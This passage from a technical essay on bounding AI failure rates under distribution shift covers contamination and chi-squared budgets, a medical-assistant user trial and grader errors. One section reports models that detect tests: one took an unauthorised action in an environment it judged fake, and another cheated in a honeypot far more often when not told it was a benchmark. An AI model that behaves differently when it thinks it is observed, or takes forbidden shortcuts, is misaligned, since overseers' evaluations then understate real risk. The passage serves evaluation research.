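| 5% | 9.75% | 7.25% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 28.75% | 16.25% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Sampling error adds little to the bound. With 1,000 tests, the 95% interval for the 5% failure rate reaches about 6.4%, which raises the bound from 28.75% to 29.8%.

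Statisticians call this a contamination bound, after Peter Huber's 1964 model, in which an arbitrary distribution replaces a fixed fraction of the data. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, derive the same formula for general losses and compare it with two related sets. The three give quite different results when applied to the assistant's test cases with a fraction of 25%.

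| Ambiguity set | What the worst case does | Worst failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | Drops a quarter of the tests, all of them successes | 6.7% |
| Contamination | Replaces a quarter of all tests, successes and failures alike, with new failures | 28.75% |
| Total variation | Replaces a quarter of the tests, all of them successes, with new failures | 30% |

Trimming doesn't help here because it only reweights cases already in the tests. The choice between the contamination formula and the total variation bound depends on what the 25% limit means. The contamination formula is right if new context makes up at most 25% of each kind of request. If the limit holds only for all requests together, the new context may be concentrated in the requests that are easiest with a blank account. Suppose half the requests never fail in the tests and the other half fail 10% of the time. If all the new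 context falls in the first half and always causes failure, the deployed failure rate is 25% + 5% = 30%, which matches the total variation bound.

### A dangerous capability shown in 5% of tests

The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous capability. Suppose a model succeeds at 5% of harmful tasks when testers without special expertise use it. If skilled users with better tools make at most a quarter of real attempts, the overall success rate is at most 28.75%.

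If the deployment distribution covers only capable attackers, as it should for a cyberattack, every case in it involves the new context, so e and the bound are both 100%. The 5% result therefore puts no upper limit on how often such attackers would succeed.

The test result is still a lower limit if skilled users can always fall back on whatever the testers did. Khan and colleagues describe such assumptions, called monotonicity assumptions, as an alternative to a Lipschitz constant. For the customer-service assistant, the equivalent assumption would be that history never makes a case harder. That would bring the upper bound back down to 5%, but the company is worried that history does make cases harder.

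### When harm has no upper limit

The contamination bound is finite because a failure rate can't exceed 100%, but harm often has no upper limit. Suppose mistaken refunds cost the company an average of $1 per test, and the assistant can promise any amount to a customer with a history. If these customers make up 25% of use and cost M dollars each, the average cost is $0.75 + 0.25 × M. M has no upper limit, so the worst-case average is infinite, even if only one case in a million involves such a customer.

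To fix problems of this kind, Chen and colleagues propose using the data to find a bounded region that holds most of the reference distribution, and restricting the contamination to that region. A separate assumption limits the average loss from everything outside it. With 1,000 cases set aside to certify how much the region holds, the best guarantee available at 95% confidence is about 96% of the reference distribution.

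The repair makes sense when the reference already covers the kinds of cases that might become more common. An evaluator who built the region from blank-account tests would be assuming, without evidence, that new context rarely causes larger losses than those seen in the tests.

A limit built into the product is easier to defend. If the assistant can't grant a refund above $100, the worst-case average loss is $0.75 + 0.25 × $100 = $25.75. Another option is to bound how often large losses occur instead of the average loss. If 1% of tests cost more than $50, at most 25.75% of deployed cases do, even when the largest loss is unknown.

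### Bounds that are wider than necessary

The contamination bound is sharp, meaning some assistant consistent with the tests would reach it. A DRO calculation can give a wider range if it allows changes to what the evaluator has already measured.

Meza gives an example in which 40% of a population work and earn above some threshold, and another 20% do not work and have unknown incomes. The true share above the threshold is therefore between 40% and 60%. If an analyst instead assumes that everyone in the unknown group is below the threshold, and then considers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 0.2, the range becomes 20% to 60%, because some of those distributions also change the recorded incomes of workers.

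Meza's remedy is to change the reference. If the analyst assumes that half of the unknown group is above the threshold, the reference share is 50%. A distance of 0.1 then covers every possibility, and the interval is exactly 40% to 60%.

A poor reference matters more in the assistant example because it affects the upper end of the interval. If the company initially assumes that the assistant fails every case with new context, the reference failure rate is 28.75%, and the company needs a distance of 0.25 to include an assistant that fails none of those cases. The upper end is then 53.75%, although no assistant consistent with the tests and the 25% limit could fail more than 28.75% of the time. If the company instead assumes that the assistant fails half of those cases, the reference is 16.25%, the distance is 0.125 and the upper end is 28.75%. The company could also hold the measured failure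 rate fixed and vary only the unknown part, as the contamination formula does.

### Is a bound this wide useful?

An obvious objection is that we already know, without a calculation, that an untested assistant might fail. A bound of 100% rules nothing out, and a range from 3.75% to 28.75% is too wide for most purposes.

The width accurately reflects the evidence, and any narrower range would depend on an assumption that the tests can't support. But a decision-maker can also use the formula to check whether an action remains justified for every value the evidence allows, as Mukundan and colleagues suggest. Suppose the company will accept a failure rate of up to 10%. The bound stays below that as long as new context makes up no more than 5.3% of use. This is the break-even budget, the smallest budget at which the bound crosses the threshold. The company may not know the exact share of customers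 with relevant history, but its staff can probably say whether it is above or below one in twenty.

Huang recommends a similar calculation for the other unknown, to find how different the omitted group would have to be to overturn a result. If the new context makes up 25% of use, the overall failure rate exceeds 10% only if the assistant fails in more than 25% of the new cases. People who have handled such cases can judge whether that is plausible and openly debate it.

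By the same formula, improving the assistant until it passed every blank-account test would lower the bound at a 25% share only from 28.75% to 25%, so no score on these tests could bring it below 10%.

Comparisons between products are even more sensitive to missing context. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) uses a result by Horowitz and Manski for choosing between two treatments when some outcomes are missing or unusable. The range of possible differences between the treatments is as wide as the two groups' unknown shares added together. Suppose a rival assistant fails 15% of the blank-account tests and the company's own fails 5%. If new context makes up 25% of use, the company's assistant could be anywhere from 32.5 percentage points better to 17.5 points worse. It is certain to be better only if new context makes up less than about 9% of use.

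The company can also change the deployment to fit the evidence. If it sends every customer with a relevant history to a human, the assistant no longer encounters the new context, and the 5% figure applies again as long as the remaining requests resemble the tests. Researchers who restrict their conclusions to the population they studied have to give up on the original question, but a company can restrict the assistant to the kinds of requests it was tested on.

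The objection is right that a company that insisted on a guaranteed failure rate below 10% would reject the assistant in world A, which fails only 5% of the time, along with the one in world B. If the human staff it would replace fail 20% of the time, rejecting the assistant in world A would be a serious mistake. When the range of possible failure rates includes some that would justify deployment and some that wouldn't, the company has to rely on judgement about similar products or gather different evidence.

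## How large should the deviation budget be?

So far, the limit on deviation has been taken as given. For the customer-service assistant, it was a chi-squared budget of 0.25 or a cap of 25% on new context. Both matched the true share of history-dependent cases because the example is invented. A real company has to guess that share, and its guess greatly affects the bound. With recorded context, a chi-squared budget of 0.11 gives a bound of 15%, while a budget of 1 gives 25%.

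Test data can't determine the budget, because the budget limits the distance between the test distribution and the deployment distribution, and the tests are a sample from only the first. Suppose history matters in 15% of one company's deployment cases and 40% of another's. Both could run the same 1,000 tests and get the same results, yet the first company needs a budget of about 0.03 and the second a budget of 1.

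A budget that is too small may leave the real deployment outside the ambiguity set, and one that is too large makes the analyst more cautious than necessary. Li, Mao and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible if the analyst knows nothing about the shift beyond the original sample.

### Why validation on the tests is circular

Machine-learning practitioners usually choose a setting like this by validation. They hold back part of the data, try several values on the rest, and keep the value that does best on the held-back part. But in this case the held-back data also comes from the test distribution, so it contains none of the shift that the budget is meant to cover.

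Suppose the company splits its 1,000 tests at random into two halves and looks for a budget that covers the difference between them. By chance, the halves will have slightly different shares of history-dependent cases. The average chi-squared divergence between them is about 2/500 = 0.004, roughly a sixtieth of the 0.25 the company needs. With 100,000 tests, the same procedure would give 0.00004, so more testing moves the budget even further below what the company needs.

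A deliberately uneven split doesn't help either. If the evaluator moved history-dependent cases into the held-back part until it looked very different from the rest, validation would only measure the shift the evaluator had built in.

Settings that worked well for training robust models are also a poor guide to the size of the budget. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 60,000 configurations of training methods on natural shifts in five tabular datasets. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and choices such as the type of model affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius. A radius can therefore work well in training for reasons unrelated to the size of the shift, though this doesn't undermine a bound on a finished system.

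DRUM avoided the circularity by tuning its budget on Singapore patients with known outcomes. An evaluator without deployment records needs another source of information.

### Hiding a variable that the evaluator knows

An evaluator can set the budget using a variable that was recorded in both the tests and deployment. The evaluator removes this variable from the observed covariates, measures how much its distribution for a given task changed between the tests and deployment, and uses the result as a budget for the context that is actually missing.

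*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* includes an experiment with US census data. The researchers trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, but did not give it the person's education level. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. They decomposed the drop and attributed 6.3 points of it, with a standard error of about one point, to a difference in employment rates among people with the same values of the other covariates. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

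A loss of that size implies a minimum shift in the hidden context. Among the kinds of people common to both states, the error rate rose by 6.3 points from about 31%, which is a chi-squared divergence of

0.063² / (0.31 × 0.69) = 0.019

between the two distributions of errors. By the data-processing inequality, the hidden context must have shifted by at least as much. An outcome budget of 0.019 would put the assistant's failure rate at no more than 14.1%.

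To apply the method to the assistant, suppose the company knows which customers use its phone app. They make up 20% of the tests and 36% of deployment, a chi-squared divergence of 0.16. Using that as the budget for customer history gives a bound of 16%, below the true rate of 17.5%. The method fails here because history shifted more than app use did. That could easily happen in practice, since testers can copy only the customer characteristics that the company records.

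One variable can also matter far more than the others. Liu and colleagues found that a model lost 10.3 points of accuracy when it moved from California to Puerto Rico. Adding a feature for people's ability to speak English cut the loss to 2.1 points. An evaluator who hid a less important variable could have arrived at a much smaller budget. It is safer to hide several variables, singly and in groups, and use the largest result.

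### Past sites and releases

A company with logs from earlier deployments can calculate how far each one deviated from its tests and set the budget at the largest deviation. If the next deployment is as likely as any of the n earlier ones to have the largest deviation, the chance that it exceeds the budget is 1/(n + 1). That chance is 20% with four earlier deployments and 5% with nineteen.

Few companies have nineteen comparable releases. The next release may differ from all of them, for example because the assistant can now remember earlier conversations and customers start to rely on it. If the company withdrew its worst releases early, the logs from those releases may be too short to show how large the deviation was.

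Studies of other populations give some idea of what to expect. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of populations in which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. In 87% of the pairs, a shift in outcomes given the covariates caused more than half of the loss. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, 2024) analysed 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets and also found that such shifts were more prevalent than covariate shifts. Image data show the opposite pattern. Zeng and colleagues explain that an image usually contains everything needed for the prediction, while tables often lack important variables. Requests to an assistant are more like the tables. For example, "Where is my refund?" leaves out the customer's history.

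#### Do observed shifts predict unobserved ones?

If the change in requests indicated the size of the deviation, an evaluator could use it to set the budget. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested this idea in *Beyond Reweighting*, using 680 studies from two large replication projects in which 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses. Adjusting for observed covariates did not explain why results differed between sites. They also cite work by Lu and colleagues in which covariates explained less than 10% of such differences.

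Once the researchers had standardised both shifts, the shift in the covariates was usually an upper limit on the shift in outcomes given the covariates. The observed variables could therefore often bound the unobserved shift, even though they couldn't correct for it.

The billing and delivery example shows how an evaluator might use this. Billing requests rise from 50% of the tests to 75% of deployment, a chi-squared divergence of 0.25. With 0.25 as the budget for context given the request, averaged over the deployed requests, the bound is

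11.5% + √(0.25 × 0.0276) = 19.8%,

where 11.5% is the failure rate after correcting for the new mix of requests, and 0.0276 is the variance of failure rates between contexts within each kind of request. The true rate is 17.5%, so the bound holds. The context actually shifted by 0.13.

The rule fails if the evaluator has already matched the test requests to the deployed mix, as a careful evaluator would. The observed shift is then zero, so the rule gives a budget of zero even if the test accounts look nothing like real ones. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler also limit their finding to natural, non-adversarial shifts. The difference between a test suite and real use partly depends on the testers' choices, so the finding may not apply to it.

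*Beyond Reweighting* also tried worst-case intervals based on KL divergence. They contained the target results but were much wider than intervals based on the observed pattern. A natural shift makes some difficult contexts more common and others rarer, so the effects partly cancel, while a worst-case shift makes harder contexts more common and easier ones rarer. Suppose there are 101 contexts and a shift with a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 is equally likely to point in any direction. Its typical effect is the worst-case effect divided by √100. If failure rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across contexts, the worst-case effect is 7.5 points and the typical effect is 0.75. The smaller figure would be reasonable for sites that differ haphazardly, but not for an assistant whose real customers have longer histories than its test customers.

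### A small labelled sample from deployment

Even a few deployment cases can help set the budget. Suppose the company gets permission to examine 100 random cases and finds that history matters in 25 of them. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 17.5% to 34.3%. The upper end corresponds to a chi-squared budget of 0.66 and a failure rate of 22.2%, before any allowance for sampling error in the tests.

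The company could instead grade the assistant's answers in those 100 cases. If it found 18 failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 11.7% to 26.7%. The upper limit is lower when the company labels the context, because the tests have already measured the failure rate in each context. However, only labelling relies on conditional stability. Grading also makes a deviation budget unnecessary for the period and customers that the sample represents.

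Liu and colleagues found that a small validation sample from the target population helped a lot in choosing between models, but setting a budget takes more data. Zeng and colleagues used 32 labelled cases in one of their baselines for adapting to a new population. If history mattered in 8 of 32 cases, the confidence interval for the share of cases where it matters would run from 13% to 42%. To show that the share is below 30% when it is really 25%, the company would need to label about 330 cases.

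The sample also has to be representative. Customers who agree to let a company read their conversations may have fewer disputes with it than those who refuse. The company would then need another budget for the difference between the two groups, though probably a smaller one.

### Expert judgement, written down first

Without any deployment data, the budget has to come from people who know the customers. Nobody has a useful intuition about chi-squared divergence, so the evaluator should ask about the share of cases that depend on history and convert the answer. If history matters in 10% of the tests and q of deployment, the budget is

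(q − 0.10)² / 0.09.

Suppose three employees put the highest plausible share at 20%, 25% and 40%. Their budgets are 0.11, 0.25 and 1, which give bounds of 15%, 17.5% and 25%. If the company will accept a failure rate of up to 20%, the third answer leads to a different decision. Averaging the three shares would give a bound of 19.2% and hide the disagreement. It would be better to ask the third person what they know about the customers that the others don't.

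The staff should write down their answers and reasons before anyone calculates a bound. Otherwise they may settle on 25% because 40% would delay the launch. The company can also check the written forecast against deployment records if those later become available.

Experts may know the direction of a shift better than its size. Li, Mao and colleagues compare DRO with *robust satisficing*, which starts from a tolerated loss instead of a budget. It selects the decision whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distance from the reference grows. DRO does better when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, while robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the analyst has underestimated the size by enough.

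The customer-service company is in the second position, since it expects more history in deployment but may misjudge how much more. It should also report how fast the failure rate rises once the deviation exceeds its budget.

### Coverage as the budget grows

In *Welfare at Risk*, Lambros and Melo (2026) simulated how often a robust bound covers the true value at different budgets. They modelled a policy's effects on people in eight markets and tried to bound the average effect on the worst-affected quarter of the population. To create a shifted target population, they moved half the people in the two markets with the best results into the two with the worst. The bound counted as covering the true value if it was no more optimistic than that value.

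They use the halved chi-squared divergence, so the figures here are twice theirs. On that scale, the shift is 0.16. When the analyst knew the original population exactly, the ordinary bound was −0.091, far more optimistic than the true value of −0.206. A budget of 0.056 was enough to cover the target.

In the main experiment, the analyst had to estimate the size of each market from a sample. Lambros and Melo drew 300 samples at each of three sample sizes. With no deviation budget, coverage was close to zero at all three sample sizes, so more data did not help. Coverage rose smoothly towards 100% as the budget grew.

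| People in the sample | Budget for sampling error alone | Budget that gave 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35 | about 0.40 |
| 150 | 0.09 | about 0.18 |
| 600 | 0.02 | about 0.12 |

The middle column uses Lambros and Melo's formula for a set that should contain the sampled population 95% of the time. With 40 people, sampling error accounts for most of the necessary budget. With 600, it accounts for about a fifth, and a budget set by the formula would be too small to cover the shift even if the analyst knew the original population perfectly.

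With 600 people, a budget below the true shift of 0.16 was enough, because the worst case puts all of the deviation where it does the most damage and the actual shift did not. The assistant example has no such margin, because with only two contexts, a shift towards more history is the worst case. Even with the correct budget of 0.25, the estimated bound would fall below the true 17.5% about half the time unless the company added an allowance for sampling error.

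Lambros and Melo knew the size of the shift because they had created it in their simulation. The shift changed only the sizes of observed markets, not the effect of the policy within each market. The simulation supports the claim that a large enough budget restores coverage under those conditions, but an evaluator still has to work out how large the budget must be.

### The break-even budget

An evaluator can also work backwards from the decision to the break-even budget, as in the blank-account example with its 10% limit. If the company will accept a failure rate of up to 20%, the formulas from earlier sections give:

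- With recorded context, 10% + √(ρ × 0.0225) = 20%, so ρ = 0.01/0.0225 = 0.44.
- With unrecorded context, 10% + √(ρ × 0.09) = 20%, so ρ = 0.01/0.09 = 0.11.
- With context that never occurred in the tests, e + (1 − e) × 5% = 20%, so e = 15/95, or about 16% of deployment.

A chi-squared budget of 0.44 allows the share of history-dependent cases to triple from 10% to 30%, while a budget of 0.11 allows it only to double to 20%. The true share is 25% and the true failure rate is 17.5%, so the assistant meets the limit, but only the company that recorded the context has evidence of this.

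When a company tests with blank accounts, it has to state the break-even point as a share of new context, because a chi-squared budget excludes context that is absent from the tests.

Sampling error lowers all three figures. The last column uses the upper end of the 95% interval from 1,000 tests.

| Context in the tests | Break-even budget | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Varied and recorded | 0.44 (history in 30% of cases) | 0.24 (history in 24.7% of cases) |
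| Varied but unrecorded | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Never occurs | 16% new context | 15% new context |

The reduction is largest for recorded context because only 100 of the 1,000 tests depend on history. At the true share of 25%, the company would narrowly miss its own limit, and in this case more tests would help.

The evaluator can report a break-even budget without knowing the actual deviation. For example, the company can state that the failure rate stays below 20% as long as history matters in less than 30% of cases. If conditional stability holds and the measured failure rates are right, this is true whatever the customers are like, so people who disagree about the customers can still accept it. Researchers in causal inference use the same reasoning when they ask how much unobserved confounding it would take to cast doubt on a study's conclusion.

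Break-even budgets also help compare products. Suppose a rival assistant fails 12% of the time whether or not the customer has a history. It does worse than the company's assistant in the tests, but no change in how often history matters could push its failure rate past 20%. A buyer who is unsure about the customers might reasonably prefer it.

Somebody still has to judge whether a deviation of the break-even size is plausible. A figure of 30% is reassuring for a shop with mostly first-time buyers but alarming for an insurer whose customers usually write about an existing claim. Calling the assistant "robust up to 0.44" would obscure that difference.

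The other methods can inform this judgement. The measured shift in phone-app use was 0.16, which is well below 0.44 but above 0.11. For unrecorded context, the evaluator can also compare the break-even budget with accuracy losses observed in other models. A model with 80% accuracy would have to lose about 13 points for its errors to shift by 0.11. That is more than the 10.3 points lost between California and Puerto Rico, but not by enough to rule out a loss that large. With the allowance for sampling error, the equivalent loss is only about 10 points, close to the loss already observed, so a company would have little reason to consider itself safe.

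## Why the same task can have a different outcome in deployment

A break-even budget covers only shifts in the mix of contexts. It does not account for a failure of conditional stability, where the same task in the same context fails more often in deployment than in the tests.

The bound then needs a second allowance. If no context's failure rate is more than δ higher in deployment than in the tests, the deployed failure rate is at most the original bound plus δ. The allowance can be smaller if only some contexts get worse. If at most 25% of cases depend on history, the bound is 17.5%, which is 2.5 points below the company's limit of 20%. The failure rate in those cases could therefore rise by 10 points, from 55% to 65%, without the assistant exceeding the limit.

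An evaluator can often restore conditional stability by adding variables to U, such as the length of each history. If U included every influence on the outcome, conditional stability would hold by definition. But each added variable can also shift, which requires a larger budget. If an added variable takes a value in deployment that it never had in the tests, overlap fails and only the wide bounds for untested context remain.

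### Models that detect a test

Current models can often tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it in the written reasoning and acting on it. Conditional stability fails only if the model acts on its recognition of the test.

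Anthropic tries to measure how often that happens. In its automated audits, one AI model puts the model under study through simulated scenarios, an investigator model examines readings of the studied model's internal states, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached this score for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's tests, offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. Without one, nobody can turn the 43% into an allowance δ, because it includes choices that made the model look better, worse or about the same.

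Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave better or worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test without saying so and behaved well. In others, the model took the environment to be fake and carried out an unauthorised action. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of these transcripts, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

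*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more direct measurement from a small experiment with a honeypot, a test environment that tempts the model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

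Suppose an evaluator had run only the version with the extra sentence. To cover the rate without it, a chi-squared budget on outcomes would have to be

- 0.04² / (0.53 × 0.47) = 0.006 for Fable 5.1
- 0.27² / (0.07 × 0.93) = 1.12 for Fable 5.2.

An evaluator who had based the budget on the older model would have needed a budget more than a hundred times as large about ten weeks later. Even a budget of 1.12 may be too small for real use, because Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised the honeypot without the hint.

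Evidence from other models is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, and another in which they raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, it found "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*), mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. An allowance for test detection therefore has to be specific to the model and the behaviour.

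#### Adding detection to the context

Adding "this is a test" to U restores conditional stability but removes overlap, since the label applies to every test and to no deployment case. Adding whether the model *treats* the case as a test is more useful, because models don't treat some tests as tests, and those can stand in for deployment.

Let s be the share of tests that the assistant detects and p the test failure rate. The undetected tests make up 1 − s of the total, so even if they contain every failure, their failure rate is at most

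p / (1 − s).

This also bounds the deployed failure rate if nothing else has changed and the assistant mistakes real use for a test no more often than it detects actual tests. With a test failure rate of 10%, the bound is 16.7% if the assistant detects 40% of the tests and 50% if it detects 80%. At 90% the bound reaches 100%, so the tests no longer limit the deployed failure rate.

The evaluator also needs a reliable estimate of s. The easiest method is to count remarks about tests in the model's reasoning, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that these counts may be unreliable. If the assistant mentions a test in 10% of cases but detects one in 40%, an evaluator using the counts would report a bound of 11.1% instead of 16.7%. Readings of the model's internals can reveal some of the detections it doesn't mention. In one of Anthropic's audits,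 Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting an emotionally dependent user. Nobody mentioned graders, yet the readings described the conversation as a scoring exercise long before the model considered in its visible reasoning that it might be a role-play.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys possible remedies, including more realistic test environments, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and suppressing evaluation awareness inside the model. The first two would lower s. Suppression changes the model itself, so the evaluator has to assume that it removes the awareness and changes nothing else that affects the outcome.

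### People between the model and the result

With many systems, the outcome depends on a person who decides what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured the difference this makes.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant medical conditions.

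The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that participants using the models had, and did about as well as them at choosing a course of action.

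Information was lost both when participants described their symptoms and when they used the model's replies. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out necessary details, and only seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of all conversations, Llama 3 in 67% and Command R+ in 73%. Participants then had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggestions, about a third of them correct, and their final lists were only slightly more accurate. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice substantially. When two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar terms, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

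Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark on related questions from medical licensing exams, but in several cases they scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the participants using them succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

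The participants acted out written scenarios without the stress of a real illness, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to current products. The trial is still useful here because it tested the models on the same tasks alone and with people using them.

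#### Splitting the drop from 95% to 34%

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the trial to find what lowered the success rate, changing one feature of the test at a time. The last column below adds the chi-squared budget on outcomes that an evaluator would have needed to get from the original 5% failure rate to each later rate.

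| What the success rate measures | Success | Failure | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a complete prompt | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| The model's answer to a single query written by a patient | 83% | 17% | 0.30 |
| The model's answer in a conversation of several turns | 64% | 36% | 2.0 |
| The user's own final answer | 34% | 66% | 7.8 |

A budget of 0.25 covered the customer-service assistant's shift in context. Here it would give a bound of 15.9%, but it is too small to cover even the change to patient-written queries.

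Raman and colleagues attribute 12 points of the drop to the queries, 19 to the conversation and 30 to the user's decision. They call the assumptions about queries and conversations *task assumptions*, which an evaluator can check from conversation data. The assumption that people follow the model's answer is an *outcome assumption*, which requires data on what people do. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close about half of the gap, but note that the figures may not generalise to other studies.

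The drop in successes attributed to each change depends on the order of the changes, because each one acts on the successes that remain. Suppose each change removes the same proportion of successes wherever it comes in the order. Patient-written queries then preserve 87% of the remaining successes, conversation 77% and the user's decision 53%. If conversation came before the patient-written queries, it would account for 22 points of the drop and the queries for 9. Their total would still be 31 points, as Raman and colleagues note.

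That total stays constant only if the user's decision comes last. If it came first, it would lower success from 95% to 50.5%, a loss of 44.5 points, and the queries and conversation together would account for only 16.5 points. The conclusion that better benchmarks could close half of the gap therefore depends on the order.

Success is also defined differently for the user's decision than for the other steps. The 95%, 83% and 64% measure how often the *model* named a relevant condition, while the 34% measures how often the *user* did. Y has therefore changed, and the budget of 7.8 in the table is only arithmetic. Even a complete list of contexts would not make tests of the model's answers measure the user's answers.

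#### What enlarging the context can repair

An evaluator can easily add patient-written queries to the tests by collecting real ones. Conversations are harder to add because a user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so a transcript recorded with one model is not a fixed context for another. U should instead describe the user, including what they know and how they respond to questions, and the test has to let that user reply to the model being tested. Conditional stability is then plausible if the test users resemble the real ones.

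To bound how often users make the right decision, the evaluator has to measure those decisions or assume how they depend on the model's answers. If the model answers correctly in at least 64% of deployed cases and users adopt at least half of the correct answers, users succeed in at least 32% of cases. Without a lower limit on adoption, the guaranteed success rate is zero. In the trial, participants adopted at most 53% (34/64) of the model's correct answers, and possibly fewer, because some may have found the right answer without the model's help.

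### Updates, safeguards and graders

An evaluator may test a system that differs from the one customers use. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR later called the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early" in its report. Adding the model version to U restores conditional stability, but the tests still don't include the released version. The practical fix is to rerun the tests on the released version, and again after each update.

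Two products can also perform differently when they use the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, which are classifiers that can block a risky request or pass it to a less capable model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on TerminalBench in Anthropic's own results, because cybersecurity safeguards intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When Anthropic ran part of its behavioural audit with the safeguards on, it also found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the less capable model that took over was less aligned.

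Evaluators have scored such replacements differently. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the earlier Fable 5 handed roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's index to Claude Opus 4.8, and the firm included those answers in the score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one score that included the replacement's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

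If the evaluator can put an upper limit on the share of deployed cases that the replacement model handles, they can add that share to the bound. A different model that handles at most 8% of cases can add at most 8 percentage points to the failure rate, even if it fails every time. The customer-service assistant's bound would rise from 17.5% to 25.5%. The same applies to a new tool that affects at most 8% of cases. An evaluator who tested the complete product, with its safeguards and tools, would not need this allowance until the product changed.

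#### When the grader changes the result

Grading errors can make stable performance look unstable or hide a real decline. Evaluators who use a language model as a judge often compare some of its verdicts with human labels and use the resulting error rates to correct every system's score. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that this correction fails when the judge's accuracy depends on the *trajectory*, the sequence of actions and outputs that an agent produces.

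Let θ be the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge passes and t the share of failures that it catches. A subscript 0 marks the sample used for calibration, and an asterisk marks the cases under evaluation. In large samples, the corrected success rate is off by

[θ · (s* − s₀) + (1 − θ) · (t₀ − t*)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

Suppose the company's judge passes every success and catches every failure in cases that don't depend on history, but catches only 80% of failures in cases that do. In the tests, where history matters in 10% of cases, the judge catches 89% of all failures. In deployment, where history matters in 25% of cases, it catches 84%. The judge would report a deployed failure rate of 14.75%. Dividing by the 89% catch rate from the tests would raise this estimate to 16.6%, still below the true rate of 17.5%. The company would underestimate the failure rate in this way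 even with a perfect sample of deployment cases.

The errors can be much larger for agents. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis in which three judges passed 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In their own partly simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts.

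Enlarging U can fix the correction, but it takes more labeled data. Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the cases of interest fell in groups with enough labels to estimate the judge's accuracy; with 4,800, 80% did. Having people grade a random 12% of the cases under evaluation worked better, with an average error of about two percentage points. This method doesn't require the judge's accuracy to be the same across different sets of cases.

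### Users and attackers who adapt

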